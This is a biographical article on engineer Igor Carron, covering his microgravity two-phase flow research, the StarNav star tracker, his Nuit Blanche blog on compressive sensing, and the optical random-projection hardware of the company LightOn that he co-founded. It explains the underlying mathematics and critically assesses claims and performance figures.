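# Igor Carron: from nuclear and space engineering to LightOn

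## Education and early work in nuclear and space engineering

Igor Carron is an engineer who co-founded the Paris artificial intelligence company LightOn in 2016 and led it until he resigned in July 2026. He also wrote Nuit Blanche, a blog on compressive sensing, a way of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has values. His background is in nuclear and space engineering, and his first published research examined how liquid and gas share a container or pipe without gravity to separate them.

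Carron earned an engineering degree from the physics school of the Institut National Polytechnique de Grenoble (INPG) and a doctorate in nuclear engineering from Texas A&M University, according to LightOn's *Document d’enregistrement* (2024), the filing that preceded the company's stock market listing. *Publications*, a list from the Interphase Transport Phenomena Laboratory in Texas A&M's nuclear engineering department, includes his master's thesis, *Spatial and temporal analysis and experiments of annular two-phase flow under microgravity* (1992), and his dissertation, *Contributions to Gas-liquid Core Annular Flows* (1995). The list names no advisers, but Fred Best co-wrote every paper of Carron's on it. According to his Texas A&M profile, Best's research interests include zero-gravity two-phase flow, and he directed the NASA Center for Space Power.

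### Liquid and gas without gravity

A boiling coolant carries away far more heat per kilogram than one that only warms up, because turning liquid into vapour absorbs energy. N. Nguyen's later master's thesis from the same laboratory, *Analytical and Experimental Study of Annular Two-Phase Flow Friction Pressure Drop*, listed thermal control, high-power communications satellites, heat pumps and nuclear reactors as applications in space. A two-phase system, which carries liquid and gas together, can be smaller and lighter than a single-phase one and use less power.

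It is hard to predict how the two phases will arrange themselves. In a horizontal pipe on Earth, the liquid tends to sink to the bottom. In orbit, it may carry scattered bubbles (bubbly flow), form plugs separated by long bubbles (slug flow), or coat the wall as a film around a core of gas (annular flow). Friction and heat transfer differ between these regimes, so a designer wants a map showing the regime for each combination of gas and liquid flow rates. Best's group had been collecting data for such maps on NASA's KC-135, an aircraft that flies parabolas to produce about twenty seconds of weightlessness at a time. These flights are expensive, and a map based on them holds only for fluids and pipes like the ones on board. Carron and Best asked whether they could derive the map from theory instead.

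They used linear stability analysis, which starts from an idealised annular flow with a smooth film and adds a tiny ripple whose height varies as e^(ikx + st). Here x is distance along the pipe, t is time, and k is the wavenumber, 2π divided by the wavelength. Putting the ripple into the equations of motion for both fluids, and dropping every term that contains its height squared, gives a relation between s and k. The ripple grows if the real part of s is positive and dies away if it is negative. The wavenumber at the border between growth and decay is called the neutral wavenumber. When neither fluid is moving, surface tension alone sets it at 1/a for a gas core of radius a, so ripples longer than the core's circumference grow and shorter ones die away. When the fluids move, it also depends on their speeds, densities and viscosities. The neutral wavenumber can therefore be calculated for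 any pair of flow rates without experiments aboard an aircraft.

In *Microgravity gas/liquid flow regime maps*, a paper for a 1996 heat transfer conference in Houston, Carron and Best compared the calculated values with the flow regimes observed in experiments. The neutral wavenumber showed promise for distinguishing slug flow from annular flow and for identifying bubbly flow. It did badly on annular flow with entrainment, where the gas tears droplets off the film. This would be expected, because the theory assumes infinitesimal ripples and droplets come off waves that have grown large.

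*Gas-liquid annular flow under microgravity conditions*, a 1994 Texas A&M conference paper, reports that a single parameter separated slug flow from the other regimes with a confidence of up to 95%, for air and water and for three Freon refrigerants. Across all the regimes, the predictions were right at least 85% of the time. The paper's catalogue record lists no authors, but its title nearly repeats that of a journal article Carron and Best published the same year. The range of fluids is impressive, because a parameter tuned to one liquid would probably not work for such different ones. The 85% figure is harder to judge, because it rests on what the abstract calls "the best data available". The dissertation falls between these papers and the one for Houston, and its title describes the same geometry, a gas core inside a ring of liquid.

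Carron's earliest paper on the Interphase Transport Phenomena Laboratory's list, written with Best in 1991, concerns a related problem, separating gas from liquid. Pumps need liquid and turbines need vapour, but bubbles do not rise in orbit. Spinning the mixture inside a fixed cylinder throws the liquid to the wall and leaves the gas along the axis. In 2003 Carron and four others co-authored a paper on zero-gravity tests of an ultrasonic sensor for this type of separator. Such a sensor sends a pulse through the wall and times the echo from the surface where liquid meets gas. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of sound in the liquid gives the thickness of the layer. By 2005 the laboratory was presenting a vortex separator for nuclear power systems in microgravity, and it was still publishing on the fixed-cylinder design in 2010.

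### The Spacecraft Technology Center, a star tracker and a driverless car

Both the registration document and LightOn's *L’IA générative clé en main pour les entreprises*, an investor presentation from November 2024, give Carron the title of assistant director of the NASA-funded Spacecraft Technology Center. Public sources do not document his years there, his duties or the centre's programme. The registration document puts the job in the present tense, but this is almost certainly wrong, because the same document lists no outside post for him, current or in the previous five years. LightOn's *Our Team* page mentions only "several positions" in business development and in managing technical teams on space and nuclear projects.

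Carron's name appears on one space project, StarNav, which flew on the last mission of the space shuttle Columbia in early 2003. StarNav was a star tracker, a camera that works out which way a spacecraft is pointing from the stars in view. Turning the camera changes where each star appears in the picture, but not the angle between any two stars. A computer can therefore measure those angles, find a set of catalogue stars with matching angles, and calculate the rotation that aligns the catalogue directions with the observed ones. This method requires no prior estimate of the spacecraft's orientation and no help from the ground.

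The Battalion (2003), the Texas A&M student newspaper, described the instrument ten days after Columbia broke up on re-entry. Its optics used six elements from a commercial 35 mm camera lens, kept aligned by spacers made of Kovar, an alloy that expands little when heated. A charge-coupled device, the type of image sensor then common in digital cameras, sat behind them. Junkins, who spoke for the project, said the technique could be used in Earth orbit, solar orbit or interplanetary travel. His team had already validated it on the ground, and the flight was meant to convince the scientific community.

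The results were mixed, according to an account on Nuit Blanche (2005). The team had 30 viewing opportunities of 25 minutes each and received 32 images, or about one for every 23 minutes of viewing. The onboard computer used those images to determine where the instrument was pointing. But radiation affected the camera, and Carron, identified in the account as a scientist, said, "Eventually we had to stop". The camera never performed as expected. The same account calls the experiment "extremely successful", which is fair if the goal was a student-built prototype, made from off-the-shelf electronics, that was safe enough to fly. However, 32 images are little evidence of a working navigation sensor. It is unclear whether Carron worked on StarNav in his post at the Spacecraft Technology Center, since The Battalion credits its drawing of the instrument to a body abbreviated CSCE.

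*Finite Rate of Innovation is the reason why S_n works* (Carron, 2007) returned to a problem from nuclear engineering. That same month, Carron was also preparing an entry for the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through city streets organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. His team had gone out early in the previous race, mostly because of mechanical faults, and none of its members had a background in robotics. With a sound vehicle this time, he wanted to focus on the algorithm. He planned to base the car's decisions on manifold models, which treat a long list of sensor readings as a point on a surface of only a few dimensions, and to give it a store of earlier actions to learn from. He promised to publish the algorithm as the work progressed. He also admitted that the team had to balance passing each qualifying step against trying methods that most other entrants were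 not using, including compressive sensing.

### Neutron transport and the conjecture of April 2007

The blog post on neutrons, dated 25 April 2007, starts from the same suspicion that a big problem may hide a small one. To design a reactor or a radiation shield, an engineer needs to know how many neutrons there are at each position r, travelling in each direction Ω, with each energy E. The linear Boltzmann equation keeps the accounts. In a steady state it reads

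Ω·∇ψ + σₜψ = ∫∫ σₛ(Ω′→Ω, E′→E) ψ(r, Ω′, E′) dΩ′ dE′ + q

where ψ is the flow of neutrons at that position, direction and energy. The left side counts neutrons lost, first by streaming away and then by colliding, with σₜ as the chance of a collision per unit of path. The right side counts neutrons gained, by scattering in from other directions and energies and from sources q, which include fission. The equation is linear because neutrons hit nuclei and almost never each other. Its difficulty is size. Position takes three coordinates, direction two, energy one and time one, which makes seven; the simplest useful case, a flat slab with neutrons of a single speed, still has two.

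The S_n method, or discrete ordinates, replaces the continuum of directions with a finite set. In the slab, where μ is the cosine of the angle to the axis and scattering is equal in all directions, one picks N values μₙ with weights wₙ and solves N linked equations:

μₙ dψₙ/dx + σₜψₙ = (σₛ/2)(w₁ψ₁ + … + w_Nψ_N) + q/2

Only the bracket links the ψₙ. The usual procedure is to guess the bracket, solve for each ψₙ across the slab separately, recompute the bracket from the results, and repeat until it settles. A rival method, P_n, represents the dependence on direction as a series of spherical harmonics, which are smooth functions on the sphere, and cuts the series off after order n. Carron objected that both methods rely on ad hoc criteria for when to stop adding directions or terms. In practice, engineers add them until the answer no longer changes much.

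He thought he saw a reason in new work from signal processing. Pier Luigi Dragotti, Martin Vetterli and Thierry Blu had just published a paper on signals with a finite rate of innovation, meaning signals completely described by a limited number of parameters per unit of time. For example, K spikes (Dirac functions) at unknown positions tₖ with unknown heights aₖ look like a function on a continuum, but 2K numbers determine them. The first 2K moments, the sums of aₖtₖᵐ for m from 0 to 2K − 1, are enough to find those numbers. With one spike, the zeroth moment is a and the next is a × t, so their ratio gives the position. With more spikes, the positions are the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients come from a set of linear equations. Dragotti, Vetterli and Blu showed that blurred samples of the signal can supply the moments, provided that shifted copies of the blurring function add up to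 polynomials.

Carron conjectured that this is "probably the reason why P_n or S_n actually work". S_n represents the neutrons' directions by spikes, and the coefficients in P_n are moments over angle. If the true distribution has few degrees of freedom, a short list of coefficients would fully describe it, and the engineer could use the number of degrees of freedom to decide how many coefficients to keep. He put a question mark in the title and offered no derivation or test, but he suggested that a family of polynomials due to Jacques Devooght might be a starting point for solving the equation this way.

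The conjecture has some merit. The standard S_n directions in a slab come from Gaussian quadrature, which chooses N points and N weights to match the first 2N moments of a uniform spread of directions. Finding them takes the same algebra as recovering N spikes from 2N moments. But the recovery theorem finds the positions of the spikes from the data, whereas S_n fixes its directions before the calculation begins. Deep inside a scattering material, the flow of neutrons varies smoothly with direction, so the accuracy of Gaussian quadrature for smooth functions is already enough to explain why S_n works there. S_n does worst where the flow really is spiky, as around a small source in a nearly empty space, which is the setting closest to the conjecture's premise. There, the simulated neutrons stream only along the chosen directions and leave false gaps in between.

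The post's aside about energy is better supported. Carron noticed a "nagging" likeness between the blurring functions in the new paper and the Placzek function, which describes how neutrons from a single-energy source slow down through collisions in an infinite medium. In the textbook model, a neutron's energy after a collision is equally likely to be anywhere between its old value and a fixed fraction of that value. On the logarithmic scale that reactor physicists use, this distribution is a decaying exponential that cuts off at a fixed width, and every further collision convolves the result with the same shape again. Repeated convolution of cut-off exponentials also generates the exponential splines, one of the families of functions for which Dragotti, Vetterli and Blu proved exact recovery.

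Six days before, on 19 April, Carron had connected the two fields through a hardware proposal. Lawrence Carin, Dehong Liu and Ya Xue at Duke University had proposed putting a known, irregular material in the path of waves from an unknown source. The material mixes the waves so that each reading combines many parts of the source, and someone who has carefully calibrated the material can reconstruct an image from a few readings. Carron expected the approach to suit nuclear radiation, because the sources are difficult to modulate and the mixing has to happen on the way to the detector. He suggested characterising the material with MCNP, a program that simulates the random paths of particles, and using the method to recover the target's energy spectrum rather than its shape. He had no detector or data. LightOn later built the same arrangement with laser light, using a disordered material to do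 the mixing before any computer is involved.

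## Compressive sensing and the Nuit Blanche blog

Carron's hardware proposal of April 2007 depended on replacing many separate readings with a few mixed ones. Compressive sensing is the theory of when this works, and its name refers to compressing data while collecting it. An ordinary digital camera first records millions of pixels, and software then discards most of that information to make a smaller file. The picture loses little visible quality because photographs are nearly sparse when written as sums of wavelets, which are short ripples of different sizes and positions. A small share of the wavelets accounts for almost everything the eye can see.

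The theory of compressive sensing dates from 2004. According to *Compressed Sensing Makes Every Pixel Count*, an article for general readers in What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences, Emmanuel Candès was working with radiologists on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) when he perfectly reconstructed a test image from what should have been too little data. His colleagues suspected him of fudging. Terence Tao tried to find a counterexample, failed, and within days was helping him with the proof. Candès, Tao and Justin Romberg built a general theory, and David Donoho announced similar results the same year. Donoho's *Compressed Sensing* shows that certain classes of images with n pixels can be reconstructed from a number of measurements that grows only as n^(1/4) log^(5/2) n.

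### Recovering a sparse signal

Let x be a sparse signal, meaning a list of n numbers of which only k are not zero. A measurement multiplies each number by a known weight and adds up the results. Taking m measurements gives y = Ax, where A is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. If m is much smaller than n, infinitely many signals fit the same y, but knowing that x is sparse rules out almost all of them. *Raconte-moi ... le compressive sensing* (Foucart, 2021) explains that 2k measurements are enough in principle. But trying every possible set of positions for the non-zero values would take far too long, because ten non-zero values among a thousand can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways.

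The shortcut is to choose the signal with the smallest sum of absolute values, |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, from all those that fit y. Standard optimisation software can find it efficiently. For example, there might be three unknown numbers and two measurements, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, with both readings equal to 3. The signals (3, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 3) all fit, and their sums are 6, 4 and 3. The rule picks (0, 0, 3), which is also the sparsest. With these two measurements, the rule recovers every signal that has a single non-zero value. But if the true signal were (3, 3, 0), the rule would still return (0, 0, 3), and the mistake could not be detected from the readings.

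The rule favours sparse answers for a geometric reason. In three dimensions, the points whose coordinates have absolute values adding up to a given total form an octahedron. Its corners lie on the axes, where all but one of the coordinates are zero. If the octahedron grows from nothing until it touches the set of signals that fit y, it will usually touch at a corner or an edge. In thousands of dimensions the corners become extremely sharp, and the touching point is almost always the correct signal, which Candès calls a "miracle of high-dimensional geometry".

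The weights matter too. If a picture consists of a few bright dots, a measurement of one pixel will probably miss them, whereas a random mixture of all the pixels always carries some information about them. Mathematicians make this precise with the restricted isometry property, which requires A to change the squared length of every sufficiently sparse signal by no more than a fraction δ. The difference between two signals with k non-zero values each has at most 2k non-zero values. So if A roughly preserves the length of all such differences, two different sparse signals cannot produce the same readings. According to Foucart, the smallest-sum rule succeeds if δ is below 1/√2 for signals with up to 2k non-zero values. A random projection with Gaussian weights meets this condition with overwhelming probability once m exceeds a constant times k log(n/k). Almost every matrix of that size works,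 but in 2021 nobody knew how to construct one without randomness.

The logarithm is needed to tolerate errors. Prony's 200-year-old method, a close relative of the spike recovery Carron hoped to apply to neutrons, needs only 2k measurements, but it fails when the data contain small errors. Candès, Romberg and Tao showed in 2005 that with k log(n/k) random measurements, the error in the result is not much larger than the error in the readings. They also showed that the signal need not be exactly sparse, because the method still recovers the large values if the remaining ones are small.

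### The single-pixel camera

Richard Baraniuk and Kevin Kelly of Rice University built a camera on this principle in 2006. It has a grid of microscopic mirrors and one light sensor. The mirrors tilt towards or away from the sensor in a random pattern, so the sensor measures the total light from a random selection of points in the scene. The mirrors then switch to another random pattern for the next reading. In the notation above, each pattern is a row of A made of ones and zeros. From 1,600 readings, a computer reconstructed a recognisable picture of a soccer ball with 4,096 pixels (64 by 64), so the camera took 39% as many readings as there were pixels.

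This saving is modest compared with the thousandfold reduction that What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences suggests in its opening paragraphs. The camera also takes its readings one after another, so the scene has to keep still, and there is no picture until the computer has finished. The camera makes little sense for ordinary photography, because silicon responds to visible light and silicon sensors are cheap. Outside that range, Baraniuk said, "your $100 camera becomes a $100,000 camera". Even there, compressive sensing isn't worthwhile if the hardware that mixes the light costs more than the sensors it replaces.

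MRI avoids the problem because a scanner already measures mixtures of the whole image, and each measurement takes time, during which the patient must lie still. Foucart calls MRI the success story of the field and reports that some machines in use cut scanning time by a factor of at least eight.

### From a general science blog to a daily digest

Nuit Blanche, French for "sleepless night", was running by March 2004, when it covered DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles, a passing asteroid, the price of digital maps and a wind turbine that had blown over in Dunkirk. A post on 8 March discussed arrays of telescopes that measure the Fourier transform of the sky, one point for each pair of telescopes. A doctoral thesis had described software for placing the telescopes, and Carron found it odd that the program ignored what they would be observing. Astronomical images can be represented with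 only a few curvelets, relatives of wavelets that suit curved edges, so he reasoned that a small number of measurements should recover the whole transform.

This idea was very close to compressive sensing, and it came in the same year as the founding preprints. Carron lacked a way to choose measurements without knowing in advance which curvelets the image contained, and a way to find those curvelets afterwards. He did not follow up the idea immediately. In April 2005 he was questioning the assumption of thermal equilibrium in models of the Earth's weather (Carron, 2005).

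Carron's blog turned to compressed sensing in 2007, the year of his post on neutron transport. In September, Nuit Blanche (2007) published a short program, adapted from one by Candès, under the title "Compressed Sensing: How to wow your friends". Readers ran it and reported back. One changed a wave from sin(2x) to sin(2.01x) and found that the program no longer detected it. The reply in the comments was that the program could only find frequencies in its dictionary, which held the whole numbers from 1 to 512. Even a signal as simple as a pure tone is sparse only if the chosen representation includes it, a limit that is easy to miss in the theory.

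By the end of 2011 the blog had settled into a regular format. A researcher would write to Carron about a new paper, and he would post the letter, the abstract and a link, sometimes with a paragraph of his own. He also ran job advertisements and asked readers to name the best papers of the year. When he listed types of measurement matrix on 29 March 2012, the engineer Phil Schniter reminded him of a relevant paper, and Carron posted about it the next day.

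He sorted much of this material into reference pages. "The Big Picture in Compressive Sensing" collected reconstruction programs and the papers behind them, and a companion list covered hardware. The "Matrix Factorization Jungle" did the same for methods that break a large table of numbers into a product of simpler ones. The two subjects share their mathematics, with a table's rank (the number of independent patterns in it) corresponding to the number of non-zero values in a signal. A low-rank table can likewise be rebuilt from a fraction of its entries. For newcomers, *Teaching Compressed Sensing* arranged lectures and notes around questions such as how to map a problem onto the theory.

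Carron paid special attention to code on the blog. In December 2011 Jong Chul Ye wrote to Nuit Blanche (2011) to announce software for locating several related sparse signals at once. Carron had previously listed one of the papers with the remark "no code", and he replaced the entry with a link to the programs. Such public remarks probably encouraged some authors to release their code.

At the end of 2011, Carron thanked more than a hundred people, including Candès, Laurent Daudet, Sylvain Gigan and Florent Krzakala. Five years later, he founded LightOn with Daudet, Gigan and Krzakala, three physicists and signal processing researchers.

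### Who read it

Lei Tian, then a graduate student at MIT, told Carron in March 2012 that the blog was becoming his "must-read everyday". In autumn 2013 the mathematician Anders Hansen wrote to Nuit Blanche, "you are doing a great job". Both were writing to publicise something of their own, and Carron chose which letters to print, so their praise counts for somewhat less. Coverage elsewhere does not have this weakness. Aalborg University's *Two new publications cited at the popular blog Nuit Blance* (2013) listed a mention on the blog as media coverage. Candès and Tao wrote about Nuit Blanche in the IEEE Information Theory Society's newsletter in December 2008, according to a list of print references in *Gaussian graphical models with skggm* (Carron, 2016). The list also includes *Wired* in March 2010 and the French magazine *La Recherche* that October.

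Nuit Blanche passed six million page views in March 2017 (Nuit Blanche, 2017). If that total comes from the blog's public counter, which started in July 2010, the average was about 75,000 views a month. That is a lot for a site made up largely of abstracts in applied mathematics, although page views include repeat visits and are a poor measure of how many people were reading. The later figure of more than 7 million comes from an undated page by LightOn itself.

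### Two arguments about measurement

Carron's own contributions were mostly short, and the best of them concern what a measuring device physically does. Carron (2008) predicted growth for coded-aperture imaging, which replaces a lens with a patterned mask, because he saw it bringing together optics, radiation transport and several branches of computing. Matrices consisting mostly of zeros speed up reconstruction and take less memory, and theorists were treating their use as a purely numerical question. Carron (2012) asked what such a matrix would mean in hardware. He argued that the main function of a compressive measurement is multiplexing, or combining many inputs into one reading, so a matrix of mostly zeros amounts to a device that combines only a few.

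His answer depended on the machine. In a single-pixel camera, pointing fewer mirrors at the sensor means less light per reading, so the random arrival of photons causes more noise. In drug screening, where a laboratory tests mixtures of samples, using fewer ingredients gives the mixing robot less work and makes it less likely that the ingredients will react with one another, which would violate the assumption that their effects add up. A sensor with a narrow range also benefits, because smaller totals are less likely to exceed its maximum. These differences explain why the best matrix in theory can be the wrong one to build, although he did not give the numbers a designer would need.

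Carron made a bolder argument in December 2011, in a dispute over ankylography, a method for reconstructing a three-dimensional object from a single diffraction pattern. Critics held that one flat pattern does not contain enough information. Carron replied that the inventors' program might be favouring sparse objects without anyone, including the inventors, having noticed. If so, comparing the number of measurements with the number of unknowns would not settle whether the method could work. He thought critics could no longer ignore sparsity seven years after the founding papers of compressive sensing, though he admitted he was not sure which side bore the burden of proof.

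The following March he featured a paper in which Eliyahu Osherovich and colleagues used prior data about the object to recover far more detail than before. This supports his general point that prior knowledge can make up for missing measurements. It does not show that the original program relied on sparsity. If it did, that hidden assumption would also be a reason to distrust its pictures of objects that are not sparse.

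### The "Great Convergence" with machine learning

By 2015 Carron was applying the same reasoning to neural networks. In *The Great Convergence* (2015), on Nuit Blanche, he wrote that compressive sensing had started with linear measurements and simple programs for reconstructing the signal, and that these programs had become more elaborate. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, used non-linear measurements and could also reconstruct data very well. He therefore saw the two fields, along with matrix factorization, as working on one problem, and advised readers to watch the signal processing researchers who were moving into neural networks. One was Lawrence Carin, whose proposal for imaging through an irregular material Carron had discussed in 2007.

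His main evidence was a proof that a network with random Gaussian weights roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, with special treatment for inputs of different classes. The proof used tools from compressive sensing, so the connection is real, but it covers networks before training, and training changes the random weights into useful ones. The paper also compared its results with trained networks, and this makes the link plausible for them but doesn't prove it.

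That August a correspondent wrote to Nuit Blanche (2015) that his neural network could recover an image from compressive measurements in 0.002 seconds, at least 1,000 times faster than earlier methods. Carron thought compressive sensing could in turn yield insights into deep learning through its phase transitions, which are sharp boundaries between the numbers of measurements at which recovery nearly always succeeds and those at which it nearly always fails.

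In January 2016 Nuit Blanche (2016) featured ReconNet, a network that takes random measurements as its input. It produced better pictures than older methods when the number of measurements was 10% or 4% of the number of pixels, and at 1% it could still follow a moving object. Carron called this "a big deal". Image networks normally rely on the fact that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the frame. ReconNet worked even though random mixing scrambles positions before the network receives the measurements.

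The first compressive sensing preprint to use a generative model appeared on the blog in March 2017. A generative model is a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, so the computer can search for the list whose picture fits the measurements instead of looking for a sparse signal. Two years later, Nuit Blanche (2019) described techniques from deep learning as taking over from compressive sensing and matrix factorization. By then Carron defined the convergence as learning the tools from data "as opposed to using concept of sparsity", and he expected hardware design to follow. In 2015 he had instead expected the older theory to explain the newer one. Learning from data loses the guarantee that the smallest-sum rule provides for every sufficiently sparse signal, because a trained network can go wrong on a picture unlike those it learned from.

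Carron also pursued his interest in the subject offline, by co-organising the Paris Machine Learning meetup. The group had reached its fourth meeting by autumn 2013, before he wrote about the Great Convergence, and it met twice in March 2017. LightOn says the meetup has more than 7,000 members and calls it one of the largest data science meetups in the world, but online membership doesn't show how many people attend. It is unclear whether the meetup is still active. Nuit Blanche's listing for a LightOn workshop that Carron opened included a talk on compressive learning, which trains a model directly on random projections of the data.

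The blog has slowed down. Carron published a round-up every month in 2016 and early 2017, but a later one covered the ten months from July 2018 to April 2019. The latest known post, *A Paradigm Shift* (27 September 2025), promotes LightOn's software for searching company documents and is unrelated to compressive sensing.

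## Computing with scattered light and the founding of LightOn

Carron co-wrote *Imaging With Nature* (Liutkus, Martina and colleagues, 2014), which put his hardware idea of April 2007 into practice with laser light instead of nuclear radiation. The team built a compressive camera that used a layer of white paint as its random matrix. According to the paper's list of contributions, Carron, Laurent Daudet and Sylvain Gigan proposed using a scattering material, and other members of the team ran the experiments.

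### A camera made with white paint

Laser light passing through a layer of paint scatters off so many particles that it comes out as speckle, a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots. The pattern looks random, but the same input always produces the same speckle as long as the paint stays still. Scattering is linear, so the light wave at each point behind the paint is a weighted sum of the waves at all the points in front of it. The weights are close to independent Gaussian numbers, which work well in compressive sensing. Unlike the single-pixel camera, paint applies all its random patterns at once, so if a picture requires 500 measurements, 500 sensors behind the paint can take them simultaneously.

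The drawback is that the weights are not known in advance. The team shone known patterns through a 300-micrometre layer of zinc oxide, a white pigment, and calculated the weights from the results in less than a minute. They then displayed sparse 1,024-pixel images on the same array of micromirrors and reconstructed them from a random selection of camera pixels. Over more than 100,000 trials, they found a clear phase transition between failed and successful reconstruction. In a simulation with Gaussian weights and 3% noise, the transition occurred at nearly the same point, so the zinc oxide layer behaved much like the random matrix assumed in the theory.

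The camera reduced the number of sensors more than the number of readings. The team lit each picture in three different ways, so 300 sensors, for example, would deliver 900 readings for 1,024 pixels. The pictures were also easy to reconstruct because they consisted of scattered dots or a few waves, and they came from the micromirrors rather than from an object in front of the camera. Because a sensor records only brightness, the team needed holography, which combines the light with a reference beam, to recover the full wave. In *Intensity-only optical compressive imaging using a multiply scattering material* (2015), Rajaei, Tramel and colleagues, including Gigan, Daudet and Florent Krzakala, reconstructed handwritten digits from brightness alone, without holography.

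### From reconstructing pictures to classifying them

A program needs the weights to reconstruct a picture, but not to recognise what is in it. For recognition, the mixing must be the same every time and have the right statistics. In *Random Projections through multiple optical scattering* (2015), Saade, Caltagirone and colleagues, including Carron, Daudet, Gigan and Krzakala, therefore skipped the calibration and used the speckle directly as data for machine learning.

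They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A linear classifier, which adds up the pixels with learned weights, got 12% of the test digits wrong. A kernel method, which compares images through a more flexible measure of similarity, got only 1.31% wrong, but it required inverting a table with a row and a column for each of the 60,000 training images. With a billion images, the table would be too large to store. Random projections offer a compromise. The computer multiplies each image by a random matrix, takes the absolute values, and gives the resulting numbers (features) to the linear classifier. With 10,000 simulated features, the error was about 2%, and the computer had to invert a table with only 10,000 rows, however many images there were.

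The optical version used a green laser, an array of 1,920 by 1,080 micromirrors and a layer of titanium dioxide a few tens of micrometres thick. A mirror can only be on or off, so the team gave each pixel of a digit a block of 4 by 4 mirrors, which made 17 shades of grey. A camera behind the layer supplied up to 10,000 features. The error rate closely matched the simulation's up to about 2,000 features, then began to diverge. Adding even large amounts of noise to the simulation had not changed its results, so Saade and colleagues suspected that nearby camera pixels were not fully independent.

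MNIST is an easy test, and they acknowledged that deep neural networks did better on it. But the experiment showed that a painted glass slide could replace a large random matrix without anyone measuring the slide first. In Laboratoire Kastler Brossel's *Optical Computing*, Gigan's laboratory describes the work as the seed for LightOn.

### What the optical processing unit computes

LightOn's optical processing unit (OPU) kept this design. Micromirrors write the data x onto a laser beam, the scattering material multiplies it by a fixed random matrix M, and a camera records y = |Mx|². The entries of M are complex numbers because scattering changes both the strength of a wave and its timing. The output is squared because the camera measures brightness, which is the square of the wave's height.

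Ohana, Wacker and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Computations from Large-Scale Random Features Obtained by Optical Processing Units*, worked out what kind of similarity these features measure. Take two inputs x and z made of real numbers, multiply their features pixel by pixel, and average over many pixels. If the entries of M have an average squared size of 1, the result approaches

‖x‖²‖z‖² + (x·z)²

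where ‖x‖ is the length of x and x·z is the ordinary dot product.

The proof relies on a Gaussian matrix having no preferred direction, so for vectors of length 1 only the angle θ between them matters. Let x point along the first axis and let z have the coordinates cos θ and sin θ. A pixel with random weights u₁ and u₂ then records |u₁|² for x and |u₁ cos θ + u₂ sin θ|² for z. In their product, |u₁|⁴ averages 2, |u₁|²|u₂|² averages 1, and the remaining term averages 0, so the average product is 2cos²θ + sin²θ, or 1 + cos²θ. This is 2 for identical vectors, 1.25 for vectors 60 degrees apart, and 1 for perpendicular ones.

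Having many features helps most when the input is short. Ohana and colleagues took descriptions of photographs from pretrained neural networks and used an OPU to turn each one into 10,000 features. The classification error fell from 14.7% to 12.3% when the description had 512 numbers, but rose from 13.3% to 16.4% when it had 25,088, so that the OPU was compressing the data.

The later OPU accepted up to 1 million inputs and produced up to 2 million outputs, so M had up to 2 trillion entries. At 8 bytes each, they would fill about 16 terabytes, a thousand times the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that LightOn used for comparison. The OPU did not store them, because the arrangement of particles in the material determined their values.

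### Four founders and their backers

The group applied for a patent on 4 February 2015, in the names of Carron and four research institutions. That November the start-up project entered Agoranov, a Paris incubator, according to *Entrée en incubation du projet de startup LightOn* (2015), a press release from PSL, the university group that supported the project. PSL described Carron as an independent researcher and consultant specialising in machine learning. It credited six inventors: the four future founders, the doctoral student Alaa Saade and the postdoctoral researcher Angélique Drémeau.

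The founders formed the company on 2 June 2016, and it was registered on 21 June. Carron became chief executive. Daudet, a professor of physics and a specialist in signal processing, was chief technology officer by 2018. Gigan provided expertise in optics, and Krzakala coordinated the work on machine learning. In 2025, Daudet left day-to-day management for academia and became chair of a new Strategic Council (LightOn, 2025).

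Public money paid for much of the early science, and the European Research Council supported the 2015 experiment. In December 2018 the venture capital firm Quantonation announced its investment in LightOn (*LightOn raises funding to build a new computing paradigm for AI*, 2018). The seed round raised $3.3 million, according to Yole Group's *Optical AI processor company raises $3.3m*. Carron argued to investors that the growing use of AI would require faster hardware that consumed less power. LightOn also lists convertible bonds, repayable public advances, grants and research tax credits among its sources of finance up to 2024.

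Clarke reported in *Startup integrates optical processing within data center* that an OPU first ran in a data centre in 2017 and that LightOn worked with the cloud company OVH. LightOn then rented out OPUs through its own cloud service. On 8 March 2021 Carron announced the Appliance, a version that customers could lease from €1,900 a month and install in their own data centres. He mentioned in Nuit Blanche's *Computing with Light* (2021) that the company had just retired one of its cloud OPUs after running it full-time for more than 800 days.

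### The performance figures of 2021

That August, *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (Brossollet, Cappelli and colleagues, 2021), which Carron co-authored, presented the device at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. The paper gave its speed as 1,500 trillion operations a second (1,500 TeraOPS) on no more than 30 watts. Tom's Hardware, in *EU Announces World's First Integration of a Photonic Co-Processor in HPC*, put the rate at up to 1,900 matrix-vector multiplications a second (1.9 kHz).

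These numbers are hard to reconcile. A full-size multiplication involves 2 trillion products, so 1,900 multiplications a second would make about 3,800 trillion products, two and a half times the advertised speed. Brossollet and colleagues did not explain how they counted operations. Perhaps the OPU ran more slowly at full size, since another LightOn paper from 2021 gives about 1.2 milliseconds per projection, or roughly 1,700 trillion products a second. Or the company may have counted only independent outputs. In *Photonic computing for large-scale AI applications*, Daudet (2025) puts these at 1 million, which would halve the total to 1,900 trillion, but he also gives the speed as 2,200 TeraOPS.

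Unlike a GPU, which can multiply by any matrix its user chooses, an OPU multiplies only by the random matrix built into it. Daudet's claim that the OPU performed 200 times as many operations per watt as NVIDIA's V100 GPU therefore holds only for users who want a random projection.

### Random projections for linear algebra

Scientific computing has such users. *Photonic co-processors in HPC* (Hesslow, Cappelli and colleagues, 2021), another paper Carron co-wrote, describes using the OPU to shrink large tables of numbers before an ordinary computer works on them. Suppose the task is to calculate AᵀB, where A and B each have n rows. Multiplying both by a suitably scaled random matrix R with only m rows gives the smaller tables RA and RB. Because RᵀR is close to the identity matrix, (RA)ᵀ(RB) is close to AᵀB, and this multiplication takes only m/n as much work.

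They used the same idea to count triangles in a network, which are groups of three members who are all connected to one another. The matrix A has a 1 wherever two members are connected and a 0 elsewhere. The sum of the diagonal entries of A³ counts every triangle six times, but calculating it takes about n³ steps for n members. Replacing A with the much smaller RARᵀ reduces this to about m³ steps once the projection is done. They also applied the idea to singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into its main patterns.

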